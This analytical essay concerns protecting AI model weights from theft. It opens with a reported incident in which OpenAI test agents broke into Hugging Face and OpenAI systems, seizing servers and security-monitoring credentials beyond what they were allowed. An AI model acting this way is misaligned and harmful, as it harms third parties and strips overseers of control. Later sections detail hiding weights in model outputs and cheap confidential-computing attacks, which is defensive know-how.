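Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the damage reported in OpenAI's later technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and entered systems belonging to other companies' customers.

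On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, the agents also began an attack on OpenAI that gave them administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Axios does not report that any weights left the company. The agents were only trying to pass a test, but they gained the kind of access and credentials that someone stealing weights would want.

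SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account sceptically, since a story about a dangerously capable model is also good advertising. That scepticism was reasonable in July but is harder to justify now, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI said anything, and OpenAI (2026) brought in outside firms, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check what the models had done.

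SANS also judged the techniques mundane. The attack was new because an agent combined them from start to finish without supervision. This is the best public evidence of how easy attack skill has become to obtain. A model with enough computing time can now carry out a break-in that once took a team of specialists, and whoever can run one such agent can run hundreds. The main limit is access to the model. An unreleased research model with weakened safeguards did most of the work here, and ordinary customers had neither that model nor the weakened safeguards.

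The attack was foreseeable. Expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already indicated that frontier models could do this, according to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, Barry adds that the attack required no abilities beyond those already known in Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected something like it.

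OpenAI also had more specific warnings. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. About a month later, on 27 June, an alarm alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents, but those on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks after that. Better detection would not have helped much, because the monitoring had worked and staff did not act on the information.

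### Proving that code is correct

Testing a program can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain, because no one can try every input. Formal verification can show that none remain, within limits. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. They then prove that the code meets it for every input, and a separate program checks each step of the proof.

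The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the proof, which ran to about 200,000 lines for a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about twenty, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. The proof rules out whole families of flaws in the verified code that attackers rely on elsewhere, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

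The proof assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly, that a small amount of hand-written machine-level code was right, and that the hardware behaved as described. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some kinds of chip. A proof about software still doesn't cover side-channel or physical attacks on the chip, or show that the ciphers the software relies on will withstand attacks by AI.

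A specification can also be wrong. If it allows anyone with a valid key to read the weights, software perfectly proven to meet it will let a thief with a stolen key read them too. Applications running on a verified kernel can still have flaws. The kernel can stop a compromised application from reading another application's memory, but not from leaking data it legitimately holds, which for the program that serves a model must include the weights.

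Such proofs used to be limited to small programs because they took so much labor. At seL4's original rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. AI is changing this because it is now good at this kind of work, and the checker rejects any mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in mathematical analysis that had been open since 1991, and the next day translated the proof into Lean, a language for checking proofs (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). People have often taken months or years to translate research-level proofs into such a language.

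Mathematics is a favourable case because theorems don't change and their statements are usually short. For software, people still have to decide on the specification, and the proof needs repair whenever the code changes. A one-day result in analysis therefore doesn't show that AI would make a hundredfold saving for operating systems. If AI did achieve that saving, a million lines of code would take about 23 person-years to verify, which a company spending billions on training could easily afford.

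A developer can avoid many flaws just by shrinking the code that has to be trusted. Across their study period, Shi and colleagues found an average of 3.9 undiscovered flaws per million lines of OpenBSD and 46 per million lines of Firefox, counting only flaws that later came to light. Those rates suggest between 77 and 919 flaws if the route to the weights runs through 20 million lines of code, but fewer than one if it runs through 10,000, even before anyone attempts a proof. A team can also verify a program that small today.

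### Who gains first

There is a good argument that defenders win in the end. They have the source code and can search it for flaws before release, before any harm is done. If AI checks every change as programmers write it, r in the refill model falls along with the existing stock of flaws. Proofs can remove some kinds of flaw permanently. Attackers can't lock in an advantage in the same way, because every exploit depends on a mistake that someone may correct. AI developers are better placed than most defenders because they can use their newest models on their own systems before anyone outside has them.

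Attackers may gain first because the software already in use contains many flaws, built up over decades, and they need only a few of them. Judging by the Glasswing ledger, repair is far behind discovery. Access to the best models is also uneven, and Willison (2026), a software developer, argues that the Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence yet that this imbalance makes software harder to secure. OpenAI invited Hugging Face to join its programme for trusted defenders only after OpenAI's own models had broken into the company. Restricting a model gives its chosen users a head start, but only until other developers, or thieves, have something as good.

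The two arguments are compatible because they concern different years. Suppose the yearly risk from software flaws is 1%, and AI raises it to 4% for three years before lowering it to 0.1%.

| | Over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 18% |
| 4% for three years, then 0.1% | 11.5% | 12% | 13% |

The second path is safer over twenty years, but almost all of its risk comes in the first three. With most software, a company can recover from an early breach by rebuilding its servers and improving its code. But even flawless software later on cannot undo the theft of a developer's weights.

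Defenders may not gain the advantage for several years, so developers have a reason not to depend on it. Until then, they can keep their most dangerous models on fewer machines, with less code around them, and disconnect anything they cannot repair quickly. These measures work whichever side finds the next flaw, but they slow research and make the service more expensive to run, and a company has to keep choosing them even when nothing has gone wrong.

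## Whether custodians stay careful for decades

Expensive or slow precautions get harder to defend with every year that nothing goes wrong. A developer that has lost no weights for ten years may have excellent security, or may never have faced a capable attacker, and a manager looking for savings cannot easily tell which. The yearly risk can therefore rise even if attackers never improve, because people skip slow checks, budgets shrink, staff who remember the reason for a rule leave, and old copies of the weights end up where nobody looks.

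The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped past rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket. Vaughan concluded that the cause was a mistake, although the official inquiry had left the impression that managers knowingly broke rules to launch on time. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Their repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to accept the risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. At each review, engineers compared the latest damage with what they had already accepted, and the standard slipped a little further. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance".

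Microsoft's signing keys fit the pattern. For about two years after staff stopped replacing them, nothing told them that this was dangerous.

Even a slow decline in care matters over decades. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% just after a scare has made everyone careful, and doubles with every ten quiet years until a harmless scare, such as a foiled theft, brings it back to 0.1%.

| Time between scares | Highest yearly risk | Chance of catastrophic access in 50 years |
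|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.13% | 5.6% |
| 10 years | 0.19% | 6.7% |
| 20 years | 0.37% | 9.3% |
| No scares | 3.0% | 35% |

If custodians never became careless, the chance would be 4.9%, so even one scare every twenty years removes most of the risk that drift adds. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether custodians learn of their near misses.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

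The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and he blamed two properties of these systems. Their parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee, and a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Adding a safety device can make matters worse, because it adds another part that can interact with the others.

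Scott Sagan, who later co-wrote the guide to insider thefts of nuclear material, tested this idea on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this security alarm into the signal for war, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters and nearly took off.

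A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organizations that did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. Leaders there put reliability ahead of output, and crews trained constantly and checked one another's work. When the pace rose, whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. Staff who reported their own mistakes could expect praise.

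Perrow's theory implies a minimum risk that extra safeguards cannot reduce; only simplifying the system or abandoning it would. The Berkeley group's findings imply that the yearly risk can be very low for as long as an organisation keeps funding and attending to the conditions that produce it, and will rise when money or attention moves elsewhere. La Porte himself, writing with Ann Keller in 1996, treated keeping an institution faithful to its task for generations, as nuclear waste requires, as a separate problem from running it well today. Neither theory gives any reason to expect the risk to fall by itself.

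### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. The flight was supposed to move two racks, each holding six cruise missiles without warheads. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff had swapped one of the racks for another, but the crews' daily documents did not show the change, so the crews took an unprepared rack with its warheads still in place.

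Four groups should have checked what the missiles contained before take-off. The first did its check improperly, and the others didn't follow the procedure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the aircrew inspected only the rack of harmless missiles, and the warheads then sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours. This was a common-cause failure because everyone mistakenly believed the cargo was harmless, which made each check seem pointless.

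The habits behind the failure had developed over years. The first check was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work started, but crews had begun connecting the trailer during the check. Minot had once marked racks of harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but now used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also dropped a rule that each crew sign for bomber weapons by serial number, though it kept the rule for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some crew members did not think "verify" meant they had to look.

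Senior leaders had turned their attention elsewhere after the Cold War. In 1990, commanding the nuclear bombers and missiles was a main task of a four-star general. By 2007, the most senior people working mainly on nuclear weapons in most headquarters were colonels or their equivalents. B-52 crews said they spent between 5% and 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. In 1995, 1998 and 2006, expert panels had warned of the decline. Inspectors missed the decline, partly because some of their exercises required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

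The Board found little loss of focus among submarine crews, whose organisation had barely changed, and the worst decline in the bomber force, which had taken on many other jobs. The Berkeley group would predict this pattern. Another mistake from the same period went unnoticed for even longer. The Air Force accidentally shipped missile components to Taiwan in 2006 and did not discover the error until March 2008, according to the Pentagon's Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management.

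### What the reforms did

The Air Force responded with new leaders, a new command for its nuclear forces and far more inspections. The Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2013), based on visits in late 2012, called the nuclear forces "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission". But it warned that the zeal for perfection had become excessive.

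At the same time, missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were sharing answers to their monthly tests. Investigators learned of this only because they were searching officers' phones in a drug case. The cheating went back to at least November 2011, according to the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The inquiry implicated 100 officers and cleared nine. The pass mark was 90%, and the Air Force said none of the officers needed help to reach it. They cheated to score 100% because commanders used the scores to decide promotions.

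The Air Force removed nine leaders at the base, and the wing commander resigned. The Air Force also promised to give classroom scores less weight and to judge crews more on their work in the field.

An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) found that the reforms after 2007 had fixed some broken procedures, but that attention soon faded. The reforms had also sped up the growth of an "inspection culture" in which units prepared for inspections instead of for their real task. The review's summary was that "micro-perfection generates macro-risk to the mission". GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) reported that the department was still working through the 175 recommendations from the 2014 reviews.

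So the fix for one kind of drift caused another. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If managers treat every finding in a security audit as a disgrace, staff will learn to produce clean audits, and the managers will lose their best source of information about the real risk.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of America's weapons-grade uranium and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the storage building. They painted on its walls and hit one with a hammer.

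The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes a series of lapses that seem to illustrate Vaughan's idea. A fixed camera covering the spot where activists broke in had been out of service for about six months. A movable camera showed the activists, but its operator did not notice them, and another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance because workers often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive took a phone call in his car and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

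Managers at Y-12 received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the gaps. Guards were supposed to compensate for broken sensors by checking in person, but the contractor had cut patrols after being told to plan for a smaller budget. Y-12 still had a reputation as one of the best sites in the country. Federal officials had based its good ratings on quarterly reports, which drew on the contractors' self-assessments.

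Within a day, Y-12 designated its cameras as critical equipment and started repairs. It later put guards and equipment under one contractor and added barriers. One repaired camera failed again within days. That autumn, an inspector who had come to test the guards' knowledge found the next day's test in a guard official's patrol vehicle, according to a later report by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. In 2004, the same office had looked into leaked guard tests at the site and heard of improprieties going back to the mid-1980s. By 2015, the site had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without combining its security systems as ordered, according to the audit quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*.

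Still, no American nuclear weapon is publicly known to have been stolen in about eighty years. By the rule of three, that rules out a yearly risk much above 4%. This record is partly due to the physical nature of warheads. A warhead is heavy, and a stolen one leaves an empty space, so a count will eventually reveal the theft even if the guards missed it. Someone who steals a model can make a new copy and leave the originals in place, so counting those would not reveal the theft.

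### Smallpox in Birmingham

The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Ten months later Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with it. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and she died on 11 September 1978. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, had no doubt that her strain came from that laboratory but could not establish how it reached her, and the route is still unknown. The university disputed much of Shooter's account, and a court dismissed the case against it.

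Shooter's findings about the oversight of the laboratory are useful whatever route the virus took. An official inspector had visited for half a day in February 1976. He saw nobody at work in the smallpox room and did not compare it with the safety code item by item. The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing facilities, all of which the code called for. The advisory group approved it anyway, partly because experts pointed to a long history of safe work in worse conditions.

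Under its approval, the laboratory was asked to seek fresh clearance if its staff, facilities or work changed significantly. Its staff and work both changed, but it did not seek clearance. The head of the laboratory took on a bigger job and left the experiments to a research student who was not on the approved list. Some work took place outside the safety cabinet. In early summer 1978 the laboratory hurried to examine 22 additional strains because it planned to stop working on smallpox by the end of the year. The advisory group had no system of repeat inspections.

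Earlier warnings had not prevented Parker's infection. In 1966 a photographer who used the same studio had caught smallpox in an outbreak of 73 cases, and the university held no formal inquiry. In 1973 the virus escaped from a London laboratory and two people died. That escape led to the safety code that Birmingham only partly met.

If all three outbreaks came from laboratories, Britain had three escapes in thirteen years. A survey in the middle of that period found 19 British establishments holding the virus. If about 19 held it throughout, the risk of an escape was roughly 1.2% per laboratory per year, and the chance of at least one escape was about one in five each year. Three events are too few for a precise rate, but the total risk would have been much lower if only one laboratory, no more careful than the others, had held the virus.

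The Shooter report recommended yearly reviews and compulsory notification, but the World Health Organization's policy of closing smallpox collections probably did more to reduce the risk. By the end of 1978 only one British laboratory still held the virus, and the WHO eventually recommended keeping it at only two sites, one American and one Russian. Closing collections follows Perrow's remedy of removing hazards instead of asking more people to manage them well.

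### Boxes in a cold room

A policy of keeping few copies works only if someone finds them all. On 1 July 2014, a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus near Washington when he found twelve cardboard boxes that weren't his. They held 327 vials. Six were labelled as smallpox, and the virus in two of those could still grow.

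The labels dated from about 1946 to 1964, according to the FDA (2016), so the vials were older than the building. Nobody could establish who had made them or how they got there. The FDA had not made a full inventory when the world declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, or when stricter American rules on dangerous organisms came into force in 2003. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* reports that an NIH panel found neither agency had made any one person responsible for the room and its contents.

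The FDA then searched all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing. It now requires a named person to be responsible for every unit that stores dangerous material. When scientists leave, someone must take over their samples or destroy them. These rules would easily apply to model weights, which engineers also leave behind in snapshots and backups. Searching for weights is easier in one respect, because software can scan every disk a company knows it has, though it would miss any the company has forgotten.

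The vials caused no harm, but for half a century there were more smallpox collections than the official count. An estimate that multiplies the risk per site by the number of sites should allow for sites missing from the list.

### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation shows that risk can fall for decades in a complex industry under commercial pressure. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated the average number of passenger boardings per death.

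| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of dying per airline boarding halved about every nine years. Air travel also grew roughly tenfold, so yearly deaths fell much less, by a factor of about four. Likewise, if the number of places that hold model weights worth stealing keeps growing, the total yearly risk of theft will fall less than the risk at each place.

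An accident in 1974 shows how the decline came about. On 1 December a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

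In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA cannot punish pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Reporting is compulsory for accidents and certain serious incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates to find causes, not to assign legal blame. The FAA can then order a change to every aircraft of the affected type. It also required airliners to carry a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground.

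The parts of the airline safety system depend on each other. With tens of millions of flights a year, small failures are frequent enough to study, and a lesson from one airline reaches all of them. Careful and careless companies both have to pay for the fix, so paying for it cannot put a careful company at a disadvantage.

Even in aviation, people can become less careful over time. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, 85 of them extremely close. The FAA had not acted on these warnings.

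Custodians may also do harm deliberately, and defences against outsiders can make this easier. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that intruders could not force open. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used such a door to lock the captain out, then flew the plane into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

### What weight security lacks

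A developer may never find out that someone has copied its weights, whereas an airline always learns of a crash. Such a developer could be on the bottom row of the drift table while believing that its record was perfect. Its managers could then cite that record as evidence for cutting the security budget, since the precautions would seem either to have prevented every theft or to have been unnecessary.

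Attackers also change their methods when defenses improve, whereas metal doesn't respond to better engineering by cracking in new ways. If a developer publishes how an intruder got in, other companies can fix the same weakness, but until they do, other thieves can use the report to find it. Developers also have less data to learn from, because a handful of companies that rebuild their systems every year or so will never produce the steady statistics of an industry that flies the same types of aircraft for decades. They compete with one another and may fear that a candid report will lead to a lawsuit.

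Developers can make up for some of this by counting smaller failures that they can detect whether or not anyone tries to steal the weights. They could record how many people still have access they no longer need, how long broken monitoring goes unrepaired, and how many copies of the weights are missing from the inventory. Under aviation's rules, OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a test continue after an alarm about its agents would have had to be reported and investigated, even if no break-in had followed.

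They can also create their own near misses by having security staff mix false requests to copy the weights in with real ones and record how often approvers grant the false ones. If approvers reject 300 false requests in a row, then by the rule of three their failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A company could gather that evidence in a year, rather than waiting for 300 years without an incident.

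Such tests measure only the tricks the testers think of, and staff may learn to recognise them. The test paper in the patrol vehicle at Y-12 is a reason to have outsiders design the tests and to keep the dates secret. Regular surprise tests would still give staff the scares that keep the risk in the drift table low, without waiting for an attack.

### Institutions run by AI

The lapses at Minot, Y-12 and Birmingham all involved people who got used to a danger or replaced others who had understood it better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI could remove this weakness. They argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, could hold to a detailed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are writing about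 whole civilisations, but an institution that only had to guard model weights for fifty years would have a far easier task.

Written rules alone don't ensure that later staff understand them as intended, as the crews who misread "verify" showed. An institution could store a complete AI mind that understood the rules at the start. Decades later, custodians could run an exact copy and ask how the rules applied to something new. They could also compare newer AI staff with the original and replace any whose judgement had shifted, so boredom and retirement would no longer affect how carefully the rules were followed.

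Digital error correction would keep the stored mind intact. Suppose there are eleven copies, and that each day every bit (a single 0 or 1) has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in each copy. A computer compares the copies daily and restores each bit to the majority value. An error survives only if at least six copies flip the same bit on the same day, which has a chance of about

462 × (10^−6)^6 ≈ 5 × 10^−34

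where 462 is the number of ways to choose six copies out of eleven. For a file of one terabyte, the chance of even one surviving error in a million years is about one in a trillion. More copies would make it smaller still.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. An attacker who controls the software that compares the copies can change all eleven at once. Finnveden and colleagues rightly treat the loyalty of the AI staff and the threat from hostile outsiders as separate problems, because error correction solves neither. Those two problems make up most of the difficulty of securing weights.

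Another obstacle is that training an AI guard to recognise new attacks might also change what it tries to protect, because goals and knowledge are mixed together in the weights of today's models. If the goals were in a separate file, guarding that file would be enough to preserve them. A guard that never learned would keep its purpose but fall behind the attackers. The institution could have a newer model do the work and the original judge its actions, but the original might not understand them.

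Error correction also preserves any mistake in the original instructions. People would want the power to amend them, but whoever has that power can also relax them to save money, as Y-12's managers did when they cut patrols. Making the instructions impossible to amend would prevent this, but it would also make the original mistakes permanent. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed this claim among the weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

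For weights in particular, secrecy conflicts with error correction because extra copies make a file harder to lose but easier to steal. Intact copies don't help once one has been stolen. The guard's instructions could be public and stored everywhere, but the guard is also a model, and if it is capable enough to be dangerous, each copy of it needs guarding too.

A more modest use of AI avoids most of these problems. Much of what went wrong at Minot and Y-12 involved dull tasks, such as reading a serial number or counting broken cameras, which software can do the same way every day. The software wouldn't need goals that last a million years. People would still have to act on its warnings and pay for the repairs.

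## Hardware that limits how weights can leave

Some hardware protections keep working after staff stop paying attention. If the only connection out of a building can carry one gigabyte a day, a careless employee can't make the weights leave any faster. Hardware can also hide the weights from whoever runs the machines, and engineers have proposed a device that would never release them.

### Slow exits

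A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a typical answer is a few kilobytes of text. An egress limit exploits this difference by capping how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time. A thief who can send out 1 gigabyte a day needs about 1,000 days to remove a 1-terabyte file, or about 100 days if they first compress it to a tenth of its size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of ability, cutting some thefts from months to days.

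The delay helps only if someone notices the leak. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of noticing it each day. The chance that it stays unnoticed is then about 90% over ten days, 37% over 100 days, and 1 in 23,000 over 1,000 days (0.99^1000). Someone also has to act on the warning, which OpenAI's staff did not do after the alarm about their agents.

Capping each site's output separately gives less protection when many sites hold the same weights. A thief who controls machines at 20 sites, each limited to 1 gigabyte a day, could take a different piece from each and have the whole terabyte of weights in 50 days. The cap therefore has to cover the combined output of all the sites.

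Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) says the company had put "preliminary" egress controls, which limit the flow of outbound data, around the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic described this measure as more unusual and experimental than the rest of the more than 100 security measures it had added. Setting the limits had forced staff to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which also made intrusions easier to detect. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that removing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into many of its other systems. It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

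Anthropic gave no figure for the cap, so outsiders cannot work out how many days it would delay a theft. Anthropic also did not design the protections to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company. It listed reducing the exceptions to its controls among its remaining tasks. Exceptions are a serious weakness in egress limits because engineers sometimes have to send the weights to a new data centre, and a thief could use the same route to take a terabyte in an afternoon.

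A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) notes that companies serving models often let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. A thief who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would shut down the service and still not be low enough to stop the thief.

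### Checking the answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model generated the answers that leave the building. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then uses a random number to pick one. Computers produce these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, question and seed can nearly always reproduce the choice.

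In this scheme, the developer logs the question, the answer and the seed for every request. An isolated server reruns a random sample of the logged requests on a trusted copy of the model and compares each token in the logged answer with the one the model should have picked. To hide data in an answer, an attacker has to change some of its tokens, and the comparison reveals unlikely changes.

The repetition is not perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In the experiments, this left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. An attacker can hide data in those positions undetected, so the check slows a leak but doesn't stop it. For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity for hidden data, so a theft would take at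 least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

The next table combines the check with the cap from the earlier example for the worst case, in which the thief controls everything that leaves.

| Outgoing data per day | Full 1-terabyte file | Copy a tenth of the size | Copy a hundredth of the size |
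|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, unchecked | 1 day | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| 1 terabyte, checked | 200 days | 20 days | 2 days |
| 1 gigabyte, unchecked | 1,000 days | 100 days | 10 days |
| 1 gigabyte, checked | 550 years | 55 years | 5.5 years |

For a large public service, good compression could undo most of what the check gains. Combining the check with a tight cap is much stronger, and is practical for a model with few users. A cap of one gigabyte a day would allow roughly 250 million tokens of text, or 250,000 for each of 1,000 employees. This protection is therefore easiest to apply to unreleased internal models, which are the most worrying to lose.

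The false-alarm rate is less clear, and it matters because a security team that gets too many false alarms will learn to ignore them. The abstract gives the rate as below 10^−2, or 1%, but the paper's list of contributions gives it as 10^−2 %, or 0.01%. For a million honest tokens, the first rate means up to 10,000 false flags and the second about 100. The paper also leaves each security team to decide how to combine flags on single tokens into an alarm about a user or a machine.

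Checking answers takes less compute than generating them, because a model can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token, and the server needs to check only a sample. The checks also reveal wrong tokens with other causes, such as bugs, which gives a company a commercial reason to run the system.

The limit on leakage holds only if the checking server and the logs are secure and the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will sample. It also assumes that the weights have no other way out, so the scheme does not stop an employee from carrying off a disk. The experiments used 500 prompts and four models whose weights are public, the largest of which was far smaller than a frontier model. A determined attacker might also find prompts that leave more tokens undetermined. A coauthor works at Anthropic, which has since built a prototype.

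Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a leak that takes years to complete may be harmless, because the model would be out of date before the thief had all of it. That is plausible if the thief is a rival company, but not if the thief wants help with a weapon.

Unlike most hardware protections, egress limits are something a developer can tighten without buying new chips. Larger models also take longer to leak. But legitimate traffic grows if customers ask for more answers, or for video instead of text, and compression may keep improving. The number of days needed to leak the weights is therefore not guaranteed to rise unless the developer keeps lowering the cap.

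### Hiding the weights from the machine's owner

Egress limits guard against a thief who can already read the weights. Confidential computing tries to keep the weights from being read, even by an administrator with full control of the server. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers one for its AI chips. They rely on isolation, memory encryption and attestation.

Under isolation, the chip records which program owns each part of the memory and blocks all other programs from accessing it. It blocks even the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among its users and normally controls everything on it. Isolation works only if the chip's designers made no mistakes in these rules and the chip sets them up correctly each time it starts.

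Memory encryption scrambles data on its way from the processor to the separate memory chips, so someone who taps the wires between them cannot read it. This protection works only if the scrambled data reveals nothing by itself and nobody can tamper with it undetected. Current server chips do not fully guarantee the second condition.

Attestation is a chip's signed proof of what it is running. When a program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with its own secret key. A developer can check this proof before sending the machine the key that decrypts the weights. The attestation proves nothing if the signing key has leaked, and the developer has to trust the company that made the chip.

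*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of models that run on customers' devices, points out that even genuine proof covers only the moment it is made. A device can prove that it stores the right model without proving that it used that model for a later answer.

Attestation also doesn't establish where the machine is. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying the proof to an internet connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection from a genuine machine to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately with AI. A developer could therefore check a machine in a guarded building and then send the key to one somewhere else.

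### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

Researchers have broken these protections several times since 2025 with equipment that a hobbyist could afford. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup built for under $1,000, although an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 in parts for a more powerful attack. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it was the first attack to actively interfere with DDR5, the type of memory in today's cloud servers.

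| Attack | Made public | Equipment | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | About $50 | Intel and AMD server chips with the older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |

TEE.fail extracted signing keys from Intel machines that attestation rated as fully up to date, and could use those keys to forge attestations. It ran AI programs with no protection while passing Nvidia's check, so a developer relying on that check alone could have sent its weights to an unprotected machine.

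All of these attacks require control of the server's software and a short time alone with the machine. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail as they had to Battering RAM, saying that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks. SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. Intel also indicated that no update could change how its current chips encrypt memory. The DDRop team told both companies about its attack before publishing.

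The vendors consistently tell customers in their documents to choose a data centre they trust, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the data centre. The vendors' position leaves model weights open to the seven physical attack vectors on RAND's list.

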